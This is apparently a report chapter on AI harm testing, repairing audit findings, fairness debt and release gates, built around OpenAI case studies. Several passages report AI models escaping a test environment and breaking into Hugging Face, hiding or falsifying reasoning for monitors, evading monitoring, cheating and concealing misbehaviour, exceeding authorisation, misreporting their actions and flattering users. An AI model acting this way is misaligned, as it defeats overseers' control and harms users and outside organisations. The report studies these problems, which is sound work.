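OpenAI also says that testing begins on earlier checkpoints that are nearly identical to the final model. A former technical employee called this bad practice. Published dates often confirm that testers had early versions, but outsiders usually can't check how similar those were to the final one. SecureBio's results suggest caution about relying on tests of early versions, since versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with the same underlying checkpoint refused either 2.1% or 100% of the same requests, depending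 on how OpenAI had configured them. The results also support early testing, because SecureBio found the fault while there was time to repair it. A company can give testers an early version and then leave a few days to repeat the most important tests on the final one.

Another defence is that protection continues after launch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes safeguards from research through internal use to public release. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it monitors the model for misaligned behaviour whenever customers have it use tools, and that this takes significant computing power. The company can update such safeguards as new attacks appear, which is an advantage over products that customers download and keep.

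This defence depends on effective monitoring, but the same OpenAI overview reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers ask it to. Outsiders also can't easily check how quickly OpenAI repairs faults after launch, and an update doesn't help people whom a model has already harmed.

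Safety concerns have sometimes changed companies' schedules. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to improve security, and held back certain larger training runs for longer. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading company slowing a model because of cyber risks. The pause is good evidence that OpenAI will change its plans after a serious incident, but it is less clear whether the company would do so because a tester asked for another week.

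### Harm before release and the staff concerns of November 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face happened before launch, so extra testing time just before launch would not have prevented it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses this to argue for outside testers who work inside the company with the same access as employees. These testers could examine a model during training and check how staff respond to warning signs.

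In September 2026, OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). On 16 November it signed agreements with four organisations, including Apollo and METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but said they fell short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised.

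EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that by early December Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the four-month pilot. Apollo might therefore be unable to tell whether the models can act against users. Four months is far longer than any period in the table, but extra time doesn't help testers examine what they can't access.

Some employees doubt that testing can make the strongest models safe to release. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. The sources said that unreleased models had become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for monitors. Some insiders thought researchers could solve this, while others wanted the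 companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety.

These fears go further than the complaints about GPT-4o in 2024, when many employees objected to the rush but expected the model to pass. Two years later, the concern was that a capable model might pass a test by deceiving the people running it, in which case a longer test might not help much.

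The sources were anonymous, and two dozen people can't show what most staff think. But published documents support part of their account. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol cheating, and OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model had tried to conceal misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught and disclosed these incidents. It said it would worry more if a later model seemed much better behaved, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

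OpenAI told Mills it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company. It had already delayed the first stage of training for one recent model to allow more security work.

### Proposals for a minimum period

The 20 business days in the EU's code are guidance. A fixed waiting period would be stricter, because a company could not shorten it when a model was late. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes a legal minimum wait that would apply even before a company's own staff use a model. The company would send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of the exact version, then wait perhaps ten days at first, and up to 90 later, before using that version for anything except safety testing.

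The rule would cover only models substantially more capable than the last one to complete the wait, and the auditor could allow early use in an emergency. The company could keep training the model during the wait. annawang considered blocking the next round of training too, but decided against it, partly because companies would then submit fewer versions for testing.

A legal minimum for testing time would have helped the GPT-4o team, which had only a week to test because the launch date was already fixed. If the minimum applied to every company, none would fall behind competitors by waiting. But a waiting period doesn't ensure that anyone tests the model, so the rule would also have to guarantee testers enough access. Companies would probably also argue about which models are substantially more capable and therefore covered by the rule.

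The right length and starting point for a testing period are hard to choose. SecureBio's example suggests that ten days is too short to find a fault, repair it and test the repair. Ninety days would be longer than the time between the GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 cards, so OpenAI would have had to release less often or test several models in parallel. If the period starts at the first checkpoint, a company can change the model on the last day without further testing, but if every change restarts it, the company has a reason to leave small faults unrepaired.

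## Getting findings repaired

A harm test reduces harm only if somebody repairs what it finds. Companies will often let a responsibility team measure a product, but a repair takes engineers away from features and may delay the release or remove something customers would pay for. A finding can therefore stay open for months even when nobody disputes it.

### Why companies accept measurement more easily than repair

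Ahlawat and colleagues found that responsibility staff had much more control over identifying and measuring harms than over reducing them. Staff can compare error rates between two groups without changing a product's features or schedule, but repairs compete with the product team's own goals. The staff could talk at length about their measurements, but many admitted they knew little about how product teams weighed the results.

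One applied scientist joined a major launch to help reduce its harms and learned that the product would ship in three months regardless. The scientist summed up the instructions as "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. The obstacle was probably priority more than time, since three months is long enough for a substantial repair. The eight engineers in the planning example could complete several 20-day root-cause fixes in that period.

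Some responsibility teams have also built fairness metrics into the tools engineers use to compare versions, but engineers don't always act on them. It would help to decide in advance which metric value calls for a repair and who has to make it. Otherwise, an engineer who sees a bad fairness result beside a good business result can ship that version anyway.

Some repairs would remove a selling point. Before the release of one generative AI product, the ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs because people might misuse them. The product team refused because it saw the feature as exciting and important for sales. It kept the feature but followed the ethics team's cautious advice on other parts of the product.

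The benefit of a repair is also harder to show than the time it takes. A product manager can count the engineer-days, but if the repair works, the harm it prevents never happens. One participant said the case for ethics work was weaker than a promise to add 20% to the team's main metric by the end of the quarter. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* also reports from its interviews that proposals risked going unaddressed if they might stall a launch or take too long.

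There are also more tools for measuring problems than for getting them fixed. Ojewale and colleagues (2024) catalogued tools for auditing AI systems and found 126 for analysing performance, but only 14 for advocating changes and two for communicating results. Better tools for writing up findings would help, but teams would still need engineers to make the repairs.

### What auditors say happens to their recommendations

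In September and October 2021, Costanza-Chock and colleagues surveyed 152 people, 56 of whom had worked on an audit of an AI system (*Who Audits the Auditors?*, 2022). Some audited their own employer's products, some worked under contract, and others were independent. Eighty percent of the auditors had recommended changes that nobody implemented.

The 80% is the share of auditors who had at least one recommendation that wasn't carried out, not the share of recommendations that companies ignored. An auditor who made 50 recommendations and saw 49 carried out would still count towards it. The paper doesn't state how many auditors answered the question, and some of the recommendations may have been impractical. The survey is also five years old.

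Of 43 auditors surveyed, 28 (65%) lacked a commitment from the audited organisation to address problems within a set time. Slightly over half couldn't require specific changes before deployment, and about half couldn't require changes to engineering practices, where the root cause often lies. None of the in-house auditors reported lacking the data or technical access they needed, so their main difficulties probably came after the test.

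Companies don't always welcome measurement. An internal audit lead at a social media company described the reasoning of those that refuse it: "we're going to find a problem, then we're gonna have to fix it". Other interviewees said company lawyers discouraged audits for fear of liability. Companies therefore accept measurement most readily when it doesn't oblige them to repair anything, which is also when it does the least good.

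People working on generative AI at different companies told Ahlawat and colleagues that some problems that dominated the news after a release were ones the company had known about but not prioritized fixing. In some cases the product team and the ethics staff had different goals. In others, staff had discussed how much risk was acceptable and wanted to see how people used the product before restricting it. Waiting can be reasonable, but a company that knows about a fault can at least prepare a filter and decide who will respond if the fault causes harm.

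In the auditors' survey, 89% of respondents agreed that companies don't act on ethical problems with AI unless they face public pressure. Many respondents were researchers or advocates, who may see more of the bad cases. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes a case where pressure worked. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published tests of commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph, and the results pushed the companies to act. But the paper points out that faults corrected before release often never become public, so the known cases probably make companies look worse than they are. In a rare case that did make headlines, Amazon abandoned a potential hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women.

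### Quick fixes and root-cause fixes

The team in the planning example has four person-days left after its harm test. Writing and checking an output filter would take three, but fixing the root cause would take 20. Even a product manager who fully supports responsibility work would have to choose the filter, delay the release or take 16 person-days from features.

Many teams might choose the filter even with more time. One participant in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues guessed that product teams pick "band-aid solutions" nine times out of ten when responsibility staff aren't involved.

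A quick fix is often the right first response because it can stop a serious harm within days, while engineers may need weeks just to find the cause. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) argues that engineers have to correct deployed models faster than full retraining allows. A temporary repair can also grow into a lasting one. An engineer told Ahlawat and colleagues that a method for distinguishing types of sensitive content, built for a high-risk period, led to a broader project on such content.

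However, quick fixes can also cause harm. One company installed a company-wide blocklist before public demonstrations of its main upcoming products, evidently without testing it thoroughly, and it broke other systems. Filters that block words for particular identities can also exclude the people they are supposed to protect. A chatbot that blocks the word "gay" will produce fewer insults about gay people, but it also can't help someone find a gay support group.

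A filter also leaves the fault in the model. If the captioner team blocks "nurse", the product may start to call female doctors "assistants". Product teams that design repairs like this alone may also create extra work, because responsibility staff sometimes had to fix or completely rebuild those repairs.

Root-cause work can be hard to explain to people waiting for the product. *Preliminary Insights on Industry Practices for Addressing Fairness Debt* (de Souza Santos, de Lima and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 22 software professionals about how they deal with bias after release. Their methods included collecting more varied data, retraining the model and telling users that a solution was coming. One team kept returning to the research literature to look for a better model, but the client would ask, "Okay, but what about the software?"

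Some responsibility staff have adapted to the deadlines. One participant in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues focused on repairs that could be made at the end of development, and spent little time recommending larger ones such as new data collection. This probably gets more repairs made before each launch. But if everyone does it, few people will ask for better data, and the team will have to make another late repair, such as a filter, next time.

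### How the backlog grows

Suppose the team later gets more time and closes three findings in each six-week release, but its tests find five new ones. After eight releases, or 48 weeks, it has 40 findings, of which 24 are closed and 16 are still open. If each of the 16 needs a 20-day root-cause fix, clearing them takes 320 person-days. All eight engineers would have to stop building features for eight weeks.

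Closing five findings per release would stop the backlog from growing, but the 16 already in it would remain. To clear them over the next eight releases, the team would need to close seven per release, more than twice its current rate.

A team under pressure will tend to close the three easiest findings from each release, so the hardest ones accumulate. By the end of the eighth release, the two left over from the first would have been open for at least 42 weeks. It would be more useful for a manager to know how many severe findings are open, how old the oldest is, and how many findings the team closed with only a filter than to know that it closed 24 this year. That total alone may give the impression that the work is going well.

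A team that hardly tests will have few open findings, so a small backlog isn't necessarily a good sign. If managers reward teams for small backlogs, they may get less testing instead of more repairs.

### Fairness debt

Software engineers use the term "technical debt" for the extra work that shortcuts create later when a team takes them to ship sooner. In *Software Fairness Debt*, de Souza Santos, Freire and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to bias after reviewing 39 software engineering papers. Fairness debt builds up when decisions that save effort now make a product's unfair behaviour hard or impossible to change later. As with a loan, there is principal, which is the work needed to remove the problem, and interest, which is the penalty for leaving it in place.

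Technical debt can be a good investment if a team knows about it and manages it well, and so can postponing a minor fairness repair to ship a valuable product. But waiting may make the repair harder. *Characterizing Technical Debt and Antipatterns in AI-Based Systems* (2021) describes ethical faults so deeply embedded in a system that small changes to data or software usually can't remove them.

Technical debt mostly hurts developers, who spend about 25% of their effort on it according to research cited in *Software Fairness Debt*. They have a good reason to reduce it, because it slows their own work. With fairness debt, much of the harm falls on people outside the company. *Agentic Literacy Debt* (2026) credits the researcher Petrozzino with the point that developers and the organisations that deploy AI incur "ethical debt", while marginalised communities suffer the consequences.

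The speech recogniser from the testing example fails on 5% of requests in one accent and 8% in another. Suppose 10,000 people with the second accent each make ten requests a day. The extra three percentage points cause 3,000 more failed requests a day. If the repair is postponed by one six-week release cycle, these users have to repeat 126,000 requests, while the product team may lose nothing.

The company may suffer later if customers leave, sue or complain publicly. But that may never happen, and the product manager who postponed the repair may have moved to another team by then. Ethical debt is also easy to overlook. Engineers notice bad code when they work with it, but ethical debt often becomes visible only after deployment, as *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) notes. Even then, a company that never compares how its product works for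 different groups may not see it.

Fixing an unfair model doesn't undo the harm it has already done. If a bank retrains a biased credit model, the people the old model wrongly refused still don't have their loans. The bank would have to find and review those decisions, which is a separate job from repairing the model.

For these reasons, a promise to fix a fairness problem later deserves more suspicion than a promise to fix code later. Presbyterian Outlook's *AI has social consequences, but who pays the price?* reports that a Microsoft executive wrote in a 2023 internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about "things that can be fixed later". A company that holds this view can still repair its faults, but only if somebody keeps a list of them and later has time to work through it.

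Fairness debt has no established measure yet, and *Software Fairness Debt* leaves this for future research. As a rough substitute, a team can keep a list of open findings with each one's severity, its age and an estimate of how many people it affects.

### A repair procedure

Fairness debt accumulates when teams don't explicitly manage fairness problems, according to *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (2026). A simple way to manage them is to keep a written record for each finding. For the captioner that mislabels female doctors, it might look like this:

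| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Finding | The captioner gets 30% of pictures of female doctors wrong, compared with 3% for male doctors |
| Severity | Medium: it repeatedly demeans a group but doesn't cause injury or financial loss |
| Owner | The product manager, by name |
| Date | The retrained model ships in the release after next |
| Interim protection | Captions use "health worker" for both doctors and nurses |
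| Retest | The responsibility team repeats the original test with new pictures |
| Exception | A named director allows the next release to ship with the interim protection; this permission expires after six weeks |

None of the studies here compared teams that used such a record with teams that didn't. The closest published model for it is *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which proposes auditing research that AI has helped to automate. Each finding that needs a repair would get a deadline and an executive owner, and auditors would check the repair before lifting any restrictions.

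Severity should depend on what the fault does to people and how many it affects, not on how hard the repair is. A product manager who sets it alone would be tempted to call everything minor. The responsibility team could propose a level and the product manager could appeal. *Comprehension Audits* includes appeals to a review board, which also give auditors a chance to correct their own mistakes.

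A finding's owner has to be someone who can assign engineers to repair it. A responsibility team usually can't, so as owner it could only send reminders. The proposal avoids this problem by choosing an executive, although a busy executive may need to delegate the daily work. Companies reorganise often, so whoever takes over a team should formally take over its open findings.

The team should tie the repair date to a particular release and include the person-days for the repair in that release's plan. Until then, it can limit the harm by adding a filter or a warning, having people review risky outputs, or switching off a feature for some users, as Westpac did for children after criminals misused its payments. The team should test this interim protection too, given what happened with the company-wide blocklist.

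Retesting is the easiest step to skip, because by then the engineers believe they have fixed the problem. *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (de Souza Santos, Magalhães and Spinola, 2026), a study of four AI projects at one software company, identified ad hoc testing as a warning sign of fairness debt. Ad hoc testing also makes repairs hard to check, since a team that didn't record how it found a fault can't repeat the test.

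A small retest may not show whether a repair worked. Suppose engineers repair the speech recogniser, try it on 100 recordings of the accent that had an 8% error rate, and find five errors. The true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, so the repair may have done nothing. With 60 errors in 1,200 recordings, the range would be about 4% to 6%, and the team could be fairly confident that the recogniser had improved. The recordings should also be new. If the engineers trained the recogniser on the old ones, it may do well on those and still fail with other speakers.

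Someone other than the engineer who made the repair should decide whether it worked. In *Comprehension Audits*, the owner tells the auditors when the repair is finished, and they hold a follow-up limited to that repair. The finding becomes "Remediation Verified" only after this check. The follow-up can be short, and it prevents a team from closing a finding just because somebody changed the code.

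Sometimes the team will miss the repair deadline, and the person with authority to stop the launch will let the product ship anyway. The record of this exception should include who approved it, why, and when it expires, because an exception without an expiry date is effectively a decision never to make the repair. When the exception expires, the team must show a verified repair, switch the feature off or ask for a new exception. Sending each renewal to a more senior manager would make repeated postponement harder to hide.

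*Comprehension Audits* also recommends protecting people whose work is audited from retaliation. If a finding damages an engineer's career, colleagues will learn not to look for others.

### Before launch or over several releases

A company could require teams to repair every finding before launch. This protects users best and keeps the repairs from competing with the next release's features. Five repairs at 20 person-days each would take 100 person-days, or about two and a half weeks for eight engineers if they could divide the work evenly, which they often can't.

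A strict rule that every finding must be fixed before launch gives the team a reason to find fewer problems, because each one delays the launch. It also requires the same response to a slightly awkward caption as to a serious injury. Some of the staff Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed thought it infeasible to deal with every potential problem in a new AI product before release.

Some of them instead agreed a timetable with product teams to spread the repairs over a few releases. They required essential changes before launch and gave lower priority to those that would take longer. This makes it easier for a product manager to agree to a large repair, because the work doesn't all fall on one release. But users live with the faults in the meantime, and the responsibility team has less bargaining power once the product is out. If the team in the example makes one 20-day fix per release, it will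 deliver the fifth after 30 weeks, and by then it will have found more faults through testing.

A mixed plan is probably best for most products. Suppose two of the five findings are severe. The team could fix the root causes of those two before launch, which takes 40 person-days, and write three-day filters for the other three. The total is 49 person-days, or just over six working days for all eight engineers. The three remaining root-cause fixes would go into the next three releases, each with an owner and a date. Spreading the work over several releases isn't adequate if a severe finding has neither a repair nor good interim protection.

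### Signs that repairs are failing

A reviewer can look for these signs in the list of findings and the plans for the last few releases:

- A finding has no owner, or its owner has left the team or can't assign engineers.
- The date has moved at least twice, and the reason is always that features took longer than expected.
- The team closed a finding without a retest, or after a retest too small to show an improvement.
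- A filter that was supposed to be temporary is still there after several releases, and nobody is working on the cause.
- An exception has expired and the product is still running unchanged.
- The severity of a finding dropped shortly before launch without any new evidence.
- The team closes many minor findings while the severe ones get older.
- The same fault returns under a new name, perhaps because a filter blocked only one form of it.
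- The number of new findings falls suddenly after managers start to count open ones.

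## Deciding whether to ship with known problems

Few teams fix every known problem before launch, so someone has to decide whether the product can ship with those that remain. Without a rule agreed in advance, it will tend to ship, because a launch goes ahead unless someone decides to stop it.

### How a release gate works

A launch review works as a release gate if the company settles a few things beforehand: what the product must achieve, what evidence the team has to bring, who decides, who may object, and how the company records an exception. For the speech recogniser in the earlier examples, the answers might look like this:

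| Part of the gate | Example |
|---|---|
| Criteria | No accent has an error rate above 8%, or more than three percentage points above the best accent's |
| Evidence | A report on the version that will ship, with at least 1,200 new recordings for each accent |
| Who decides | A named director whose own goals don't include the launch date |
| Who may object | Anyone on the product team or the responsibility team; the director has to answer in writing before launch |
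| Exceptions | The approver, the reason, the interim protection and an expiry date |

The team needs to set the criteria for shipping before it sees any results. If it already knows that its speech recogniser gets 9% of requests in one accent wrong, it will probably find reasons to set the limit at 10% so that the product passes.

A company also needs a rule for missing evidence, because otherwise the easiest way for a team to pass the release gate is to test very little. It can treat a missing test as a failed one, so the team must either run the test or ask for an exception.

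Choosing who decides is harder. A product manager whose promotion depends on launching on time shouldn't decide alone, but more senior managers often have the same incentive. A former ethics worker quoted in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* said that sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team if that meant getting in the way of somebody's launch. Ethics staff in the study could advise and persuade, but they generally couldn't require changes before launch.

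In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold for the most dangerous abilities until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also requires safeguards during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

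This arrangement separates advice from the decision, so leaders who want to ship against advice have to reject an explicit recommendation. But the word "sufficiently" leaves a lot of room for judgement, and the people who decide are also responsible for the company's commercial results. How well the arrangement works therefore depends largely on how closely the board committee examines the recommendations that leaders reject.

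Exceptions belong in the same record as the repairs they postpone, and they are worth counting. If eight of the last ten releases shipped under an exception, either the release criteria are unrealistic or managers are ignoring them.

### Why engineers follow lawyers more readily than fairness teams

Engineers interviewed by Yan and colleagues treated the legal team's refusals as final but the fairness team's feedback as optional, partly because of language. Fairness staff often came from fields such as psychology and communication, and engineers had to ask what some of their phrases meant. When told that part of a model might introduce bias, one engineer wanted to know the reasoning. Another said fairness guidelines were something "we don't really have".

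The two teams also had different questions to answer. The legal team mostly gave a yes or no on whether engineers could use a particular piece of data. A fairness team that finds worse recommendations for one group has to explain what is wrong, how much it matters and what might fix it. Even when the law set a fairness goal, engineers struggled to work out how to reach it, so lawyers would probably seem less clear if they had to explain how to make a recommender fair.

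The law also doesn't cover every case. Racial discrimination is illegal in a system that recommends job candidates but not in one that recommends dates, so an engineer building dating software has no legal rule to follow.

Fairness teams can make their advice more specific, as lawyers do. "Do not sell this version to call centres until accent B's error rate is below 8%, because staff with that accent will look slower than their colleagues" gives an engineer a condition to meet and a reason for it, whereas "The recogniser may have accent bias" gives them little to act on. One engineer thought guidelines as clear as the legal team's would make the collaboration smoother. But clear wording won't be enough if engineers can still ignore the advice without explaining why.

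### What a pass mark gains and what it distorts

Engineers often want a numerical threshold for fairness. When a participant in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* recommended fairness toolkits, engineers asked, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" The ethics staff often had no clear answer because neither the law nor research provided one.

It is reasonable to ask for a fixed target. An engineer who has one can estimate the work and knows when it is finished, and a product manager can put it in the release plan. A target that everyone accepted months ago is also harder to relax in the final week before release, and nobody has to argue from scratch that 12% is too high.

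However, a team can meet a pass mark by making the product worse. Suppose the recogniser has an error rate of 5% for accent A and 9% for accent B, and the gate allows a gap of three percentage points. The team could pass by reducing the error rate for accent B to 8%, or by letting the rate for accent A rise to 6%. The example gate therefore limits the error rate itself as well as the gap.

Chance also affects the result when the true error rate is close to the limit. If the true error rate in accent B is 9% and the limit is 8%, the recogniser should fail, but with 240 recordings it will pass about one time in three. If the team may repeat the test with new recordings until it passes, the chance of at least one pass in three attempts is roughly 70%. With 1,200 recordings per attempt, the chance of passing falls to about 12% for one attempt and 32% for three. A gate should therefore limit the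 number of attempts on an unchanged product, or combine the results of all attempts.

The gate gives a team that reaches 7.9% no reason to aim for 5%, even if the next improvement would take little work. The team may also neglect harms that aren't measured. Adding one fairness metric would give engineers a reason to improve that metric, but probably not to work on everything else the fairness team cares about.

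A pass mark works best as a minimum. The decision-maker can still hold back a product that meets it if a tester reports a serious problem that the criteria don't cover, but it is uncomfortable for testers to object to a product that has passed.

### The personal risk of arguing for delay

Staff who ask for a delay may put their careers at risk. One participant in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* thought it was risky to call loudly for a product to slow down, because the process had no place for such objections. Another had started the AI ethics work at his company and then left it. He expected to be the one who noticed a problem close to launch or afterwards, and feared having to become a whistleblower with no protection. He said the people who had to tell a team to stop were often too junior to make that decision.

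Many participants thought that people from marginalised backgrounds felt this pressure more. One woman of colour said she felt obliged to speak up about harms and then had to answer hostile criticism diplomatically. Many also cited Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines, as evidence of the danger.

These accounts can't show how often companies punish staff who object. People with bad experiences may have been more willing to be interviewed, although those who feared their employer most may have refused. But fear of punishment can keep staff quiet even at a company that would never punish them.

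Known problems are also harder to fix when the person objecting has to supply the proof. An intern at a company that made money from user engagement had to look for evidence that leaving harmful activity alone would lose the company more money than slowing it down. He never saw evidence that strong, and without it the company kept putting engagement first.

A release gate can make objecting more normal. For example, the company could require each tester to write "ship", "don't ship" or "unsure" with a reason, so nobody would have to volunteer an objection and risk seeming difficult. The decision-maker would then have to respond to every "don't ship". None of these studies tested such a rule, but it would take each tester only a few minutes.

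### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of a launch that went ahead despite testers' doubts. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, meaning too eager to please users. According to OpenAI, it flattered them too much, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

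The problem began at a stage of training in which the model writes responses, OpenAI rates them using several reward signals, and highly rated responses become more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

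OpenAI had several checks before launch:

| Check | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good results |
| A/B test, comparing versions with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style; nobody explicitly reported sycophancy |
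| Safety tests that could block a launch | Mostly covered direct harms by malicious users, so they were unlikely to catch flattery |
| A launch test for sycophancy | OpenAI had none |

OpenAI then shipped the update because of the positive signals from users, despite the testers' unease. It later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Staff had also discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But none of this work had become a launch test, so the written standard had no effect on the decision to launch. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

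OpenAI's explanation suggests that managers gave more weight to what they could measure. It doesn't mention a deadline or a shortage of staff. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. An A/B test records what people like at the time, so flattery can score well even if it harms them later.

Withdrawing the update took several days:

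| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began the release |
| Friday 25 April | Completed it |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable; late that night, changed the standing instructions it gives the model, to reduce the harm |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

Users therefore had the faulty version for up to five days. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. Changing the instructions was a quick fix, and OpenAI could restore the old version quickly because it had kept a copy.

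OpenAI then changed its launch rules. It promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even if it could measure them only roughly and A/B results looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests, give expert testers' impressions more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. Because it had not announced this update in advance, it also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

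Companies rarely admit in such detail that they overrode a warning, and the admission makes the account more believable. But OpenAI chose what to include, and it didn't disclose how many testers had doubts, how strongly they objected or who made the final decision.

### Whether the new rules held

OpenAI now seems to block some launches over a model's behaviour. In September 2026, it dropped the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, according to Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in areas such as laziness but fell short on staying within its authorisation and telling users accurately what it had done.

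Deception and reliability were on the 2025 list of possible reasons to block a launch. OpenAI made the decision shortly before its developer conference, where it has often presented new products, so the timing was probably inconvenient. But nobody has publicly linked the decision to the 2025 rules, and OpenAI may have acted for other reasons. By then it was under scrutiny because its models had broken into other organisations' systems. The case also doesn't show what OpenAI would do about a fault that users enjoy.

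OpenAI had shipped the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, after finding that it could sometimes evade monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains why the company accepted this. The worrying results came mostly from tests in which staff had told the model to evade monitoring. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

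This is much better than shipping without disclosing the weakness, because customers could read about it on the day of release. However, the drop in flags is less reassuring than it looks, because a model that hides more of its misbehaviour could also receive fewer flags.

### The case for releasing early

OpenAI releases a system, watches for problems and improves the safeguards, an approach it calls iterative deployment. Supporters can point out that no test covers everything people will do with a product. OpenAI argues that real use helps it notice subtle problems, such as changes in tone.

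Frequent small releases also make faults easier to trace. If a team ships 12 changes together and the product gets worse, any one of them, or any of the 66 possible pairs, could be the cause, whereas shipping them one at a time shows which change the problem followed. The GPT-4o update combined several changes that had looked harmless separately, so releasing them one by one might have shown when the flattery increased.

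Frequent releases don't necessarily mean more breakdowns either. At the software company that He and colleagues followed, engineers undid about the same share of code changes even after the number of changes tripled, although that measure misses most fairness harms.

A staged release limits how many people a fault can reach. If OpenAI had given the GPT-4o update to 1% of weekly users for the first few days, about 5 million people could have received it instead of 500 million. A company can also release individual features in stages. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it planned to limit the model's most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Astra was the first model OpenAI planned to release that had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

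But releasing in stages helps only if somebody checks the right thing before the next stage. The GPT-4o update passed its A/B test, which was already a small release to real users. The first stage can also be too small to reveal some harms. If 1% of a speech recogniser's million users get a new version, and 1% of those have a speech impairment, the first stage includes only about 100 people with a speech impairment. The product manager may hear no complaints and release the version to everyone.

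A company also needs to be able to withdraw a release. It should keep the old version ready, practise restoring it, and name somebody who can order the withdrawal at a weekend. OpenAI still needed about 24 hours to fully restore an old version because it wanted to avoid causing new faults.

### The case against trial and error

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI's safety team in October 2026, argues that iterative deployment has become too dangerous. He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

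Robinson mainly argues that a company that learns from failures must first have them. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that their scale grows as systems become more capable, and he pointed to the break-in at Hugging Face (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). A product team can learn from a bad caption with little harm done, but the failures it learns from do more harm when the product can attack another company's network.

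*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the former staffer wants AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, with slow planning and layers of backup, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He described his former colleagues as smart and hard-working but said the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. If he is right, hiring more careful people wouldn't solve the problem unless the company also changed its schedule.

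OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it is tightening security and working more with outside testers. The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra supports part of this reply. But holding back a model doesn't prevent harm during testing, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

The GPT-4o case also supports Robinson more than it might seem to. OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy, staff had discussed it, and some testers had noticed that something was wrong. A slower process with a sycophancy test might have caught the problem before it reached users.

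The comparison with nuclear power has limits. Most AI products can't cause a disaster, and a captioning app held to power plant standards might never ship. Engineers also understand reactors much better than anyone understands large AI models, so careful planning on its own may miss unfamiliar failures. That is a reason to allow some trial and error, in settings where mistakes can't spread.

### Harms a company can notice and undo

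The disagreement turns largely on whether a company would notice a harm quickly and could reverse it. If both are true, releasing early and correcting the product can be sensible. The same product can be easy to restore and still leave lasting harm:

| Problem | How soon the company might notice | What it can undo |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot flatters its users | Within days, if many users complain | It can restore the old model, but not reverse what people did on the chatbot's advice |
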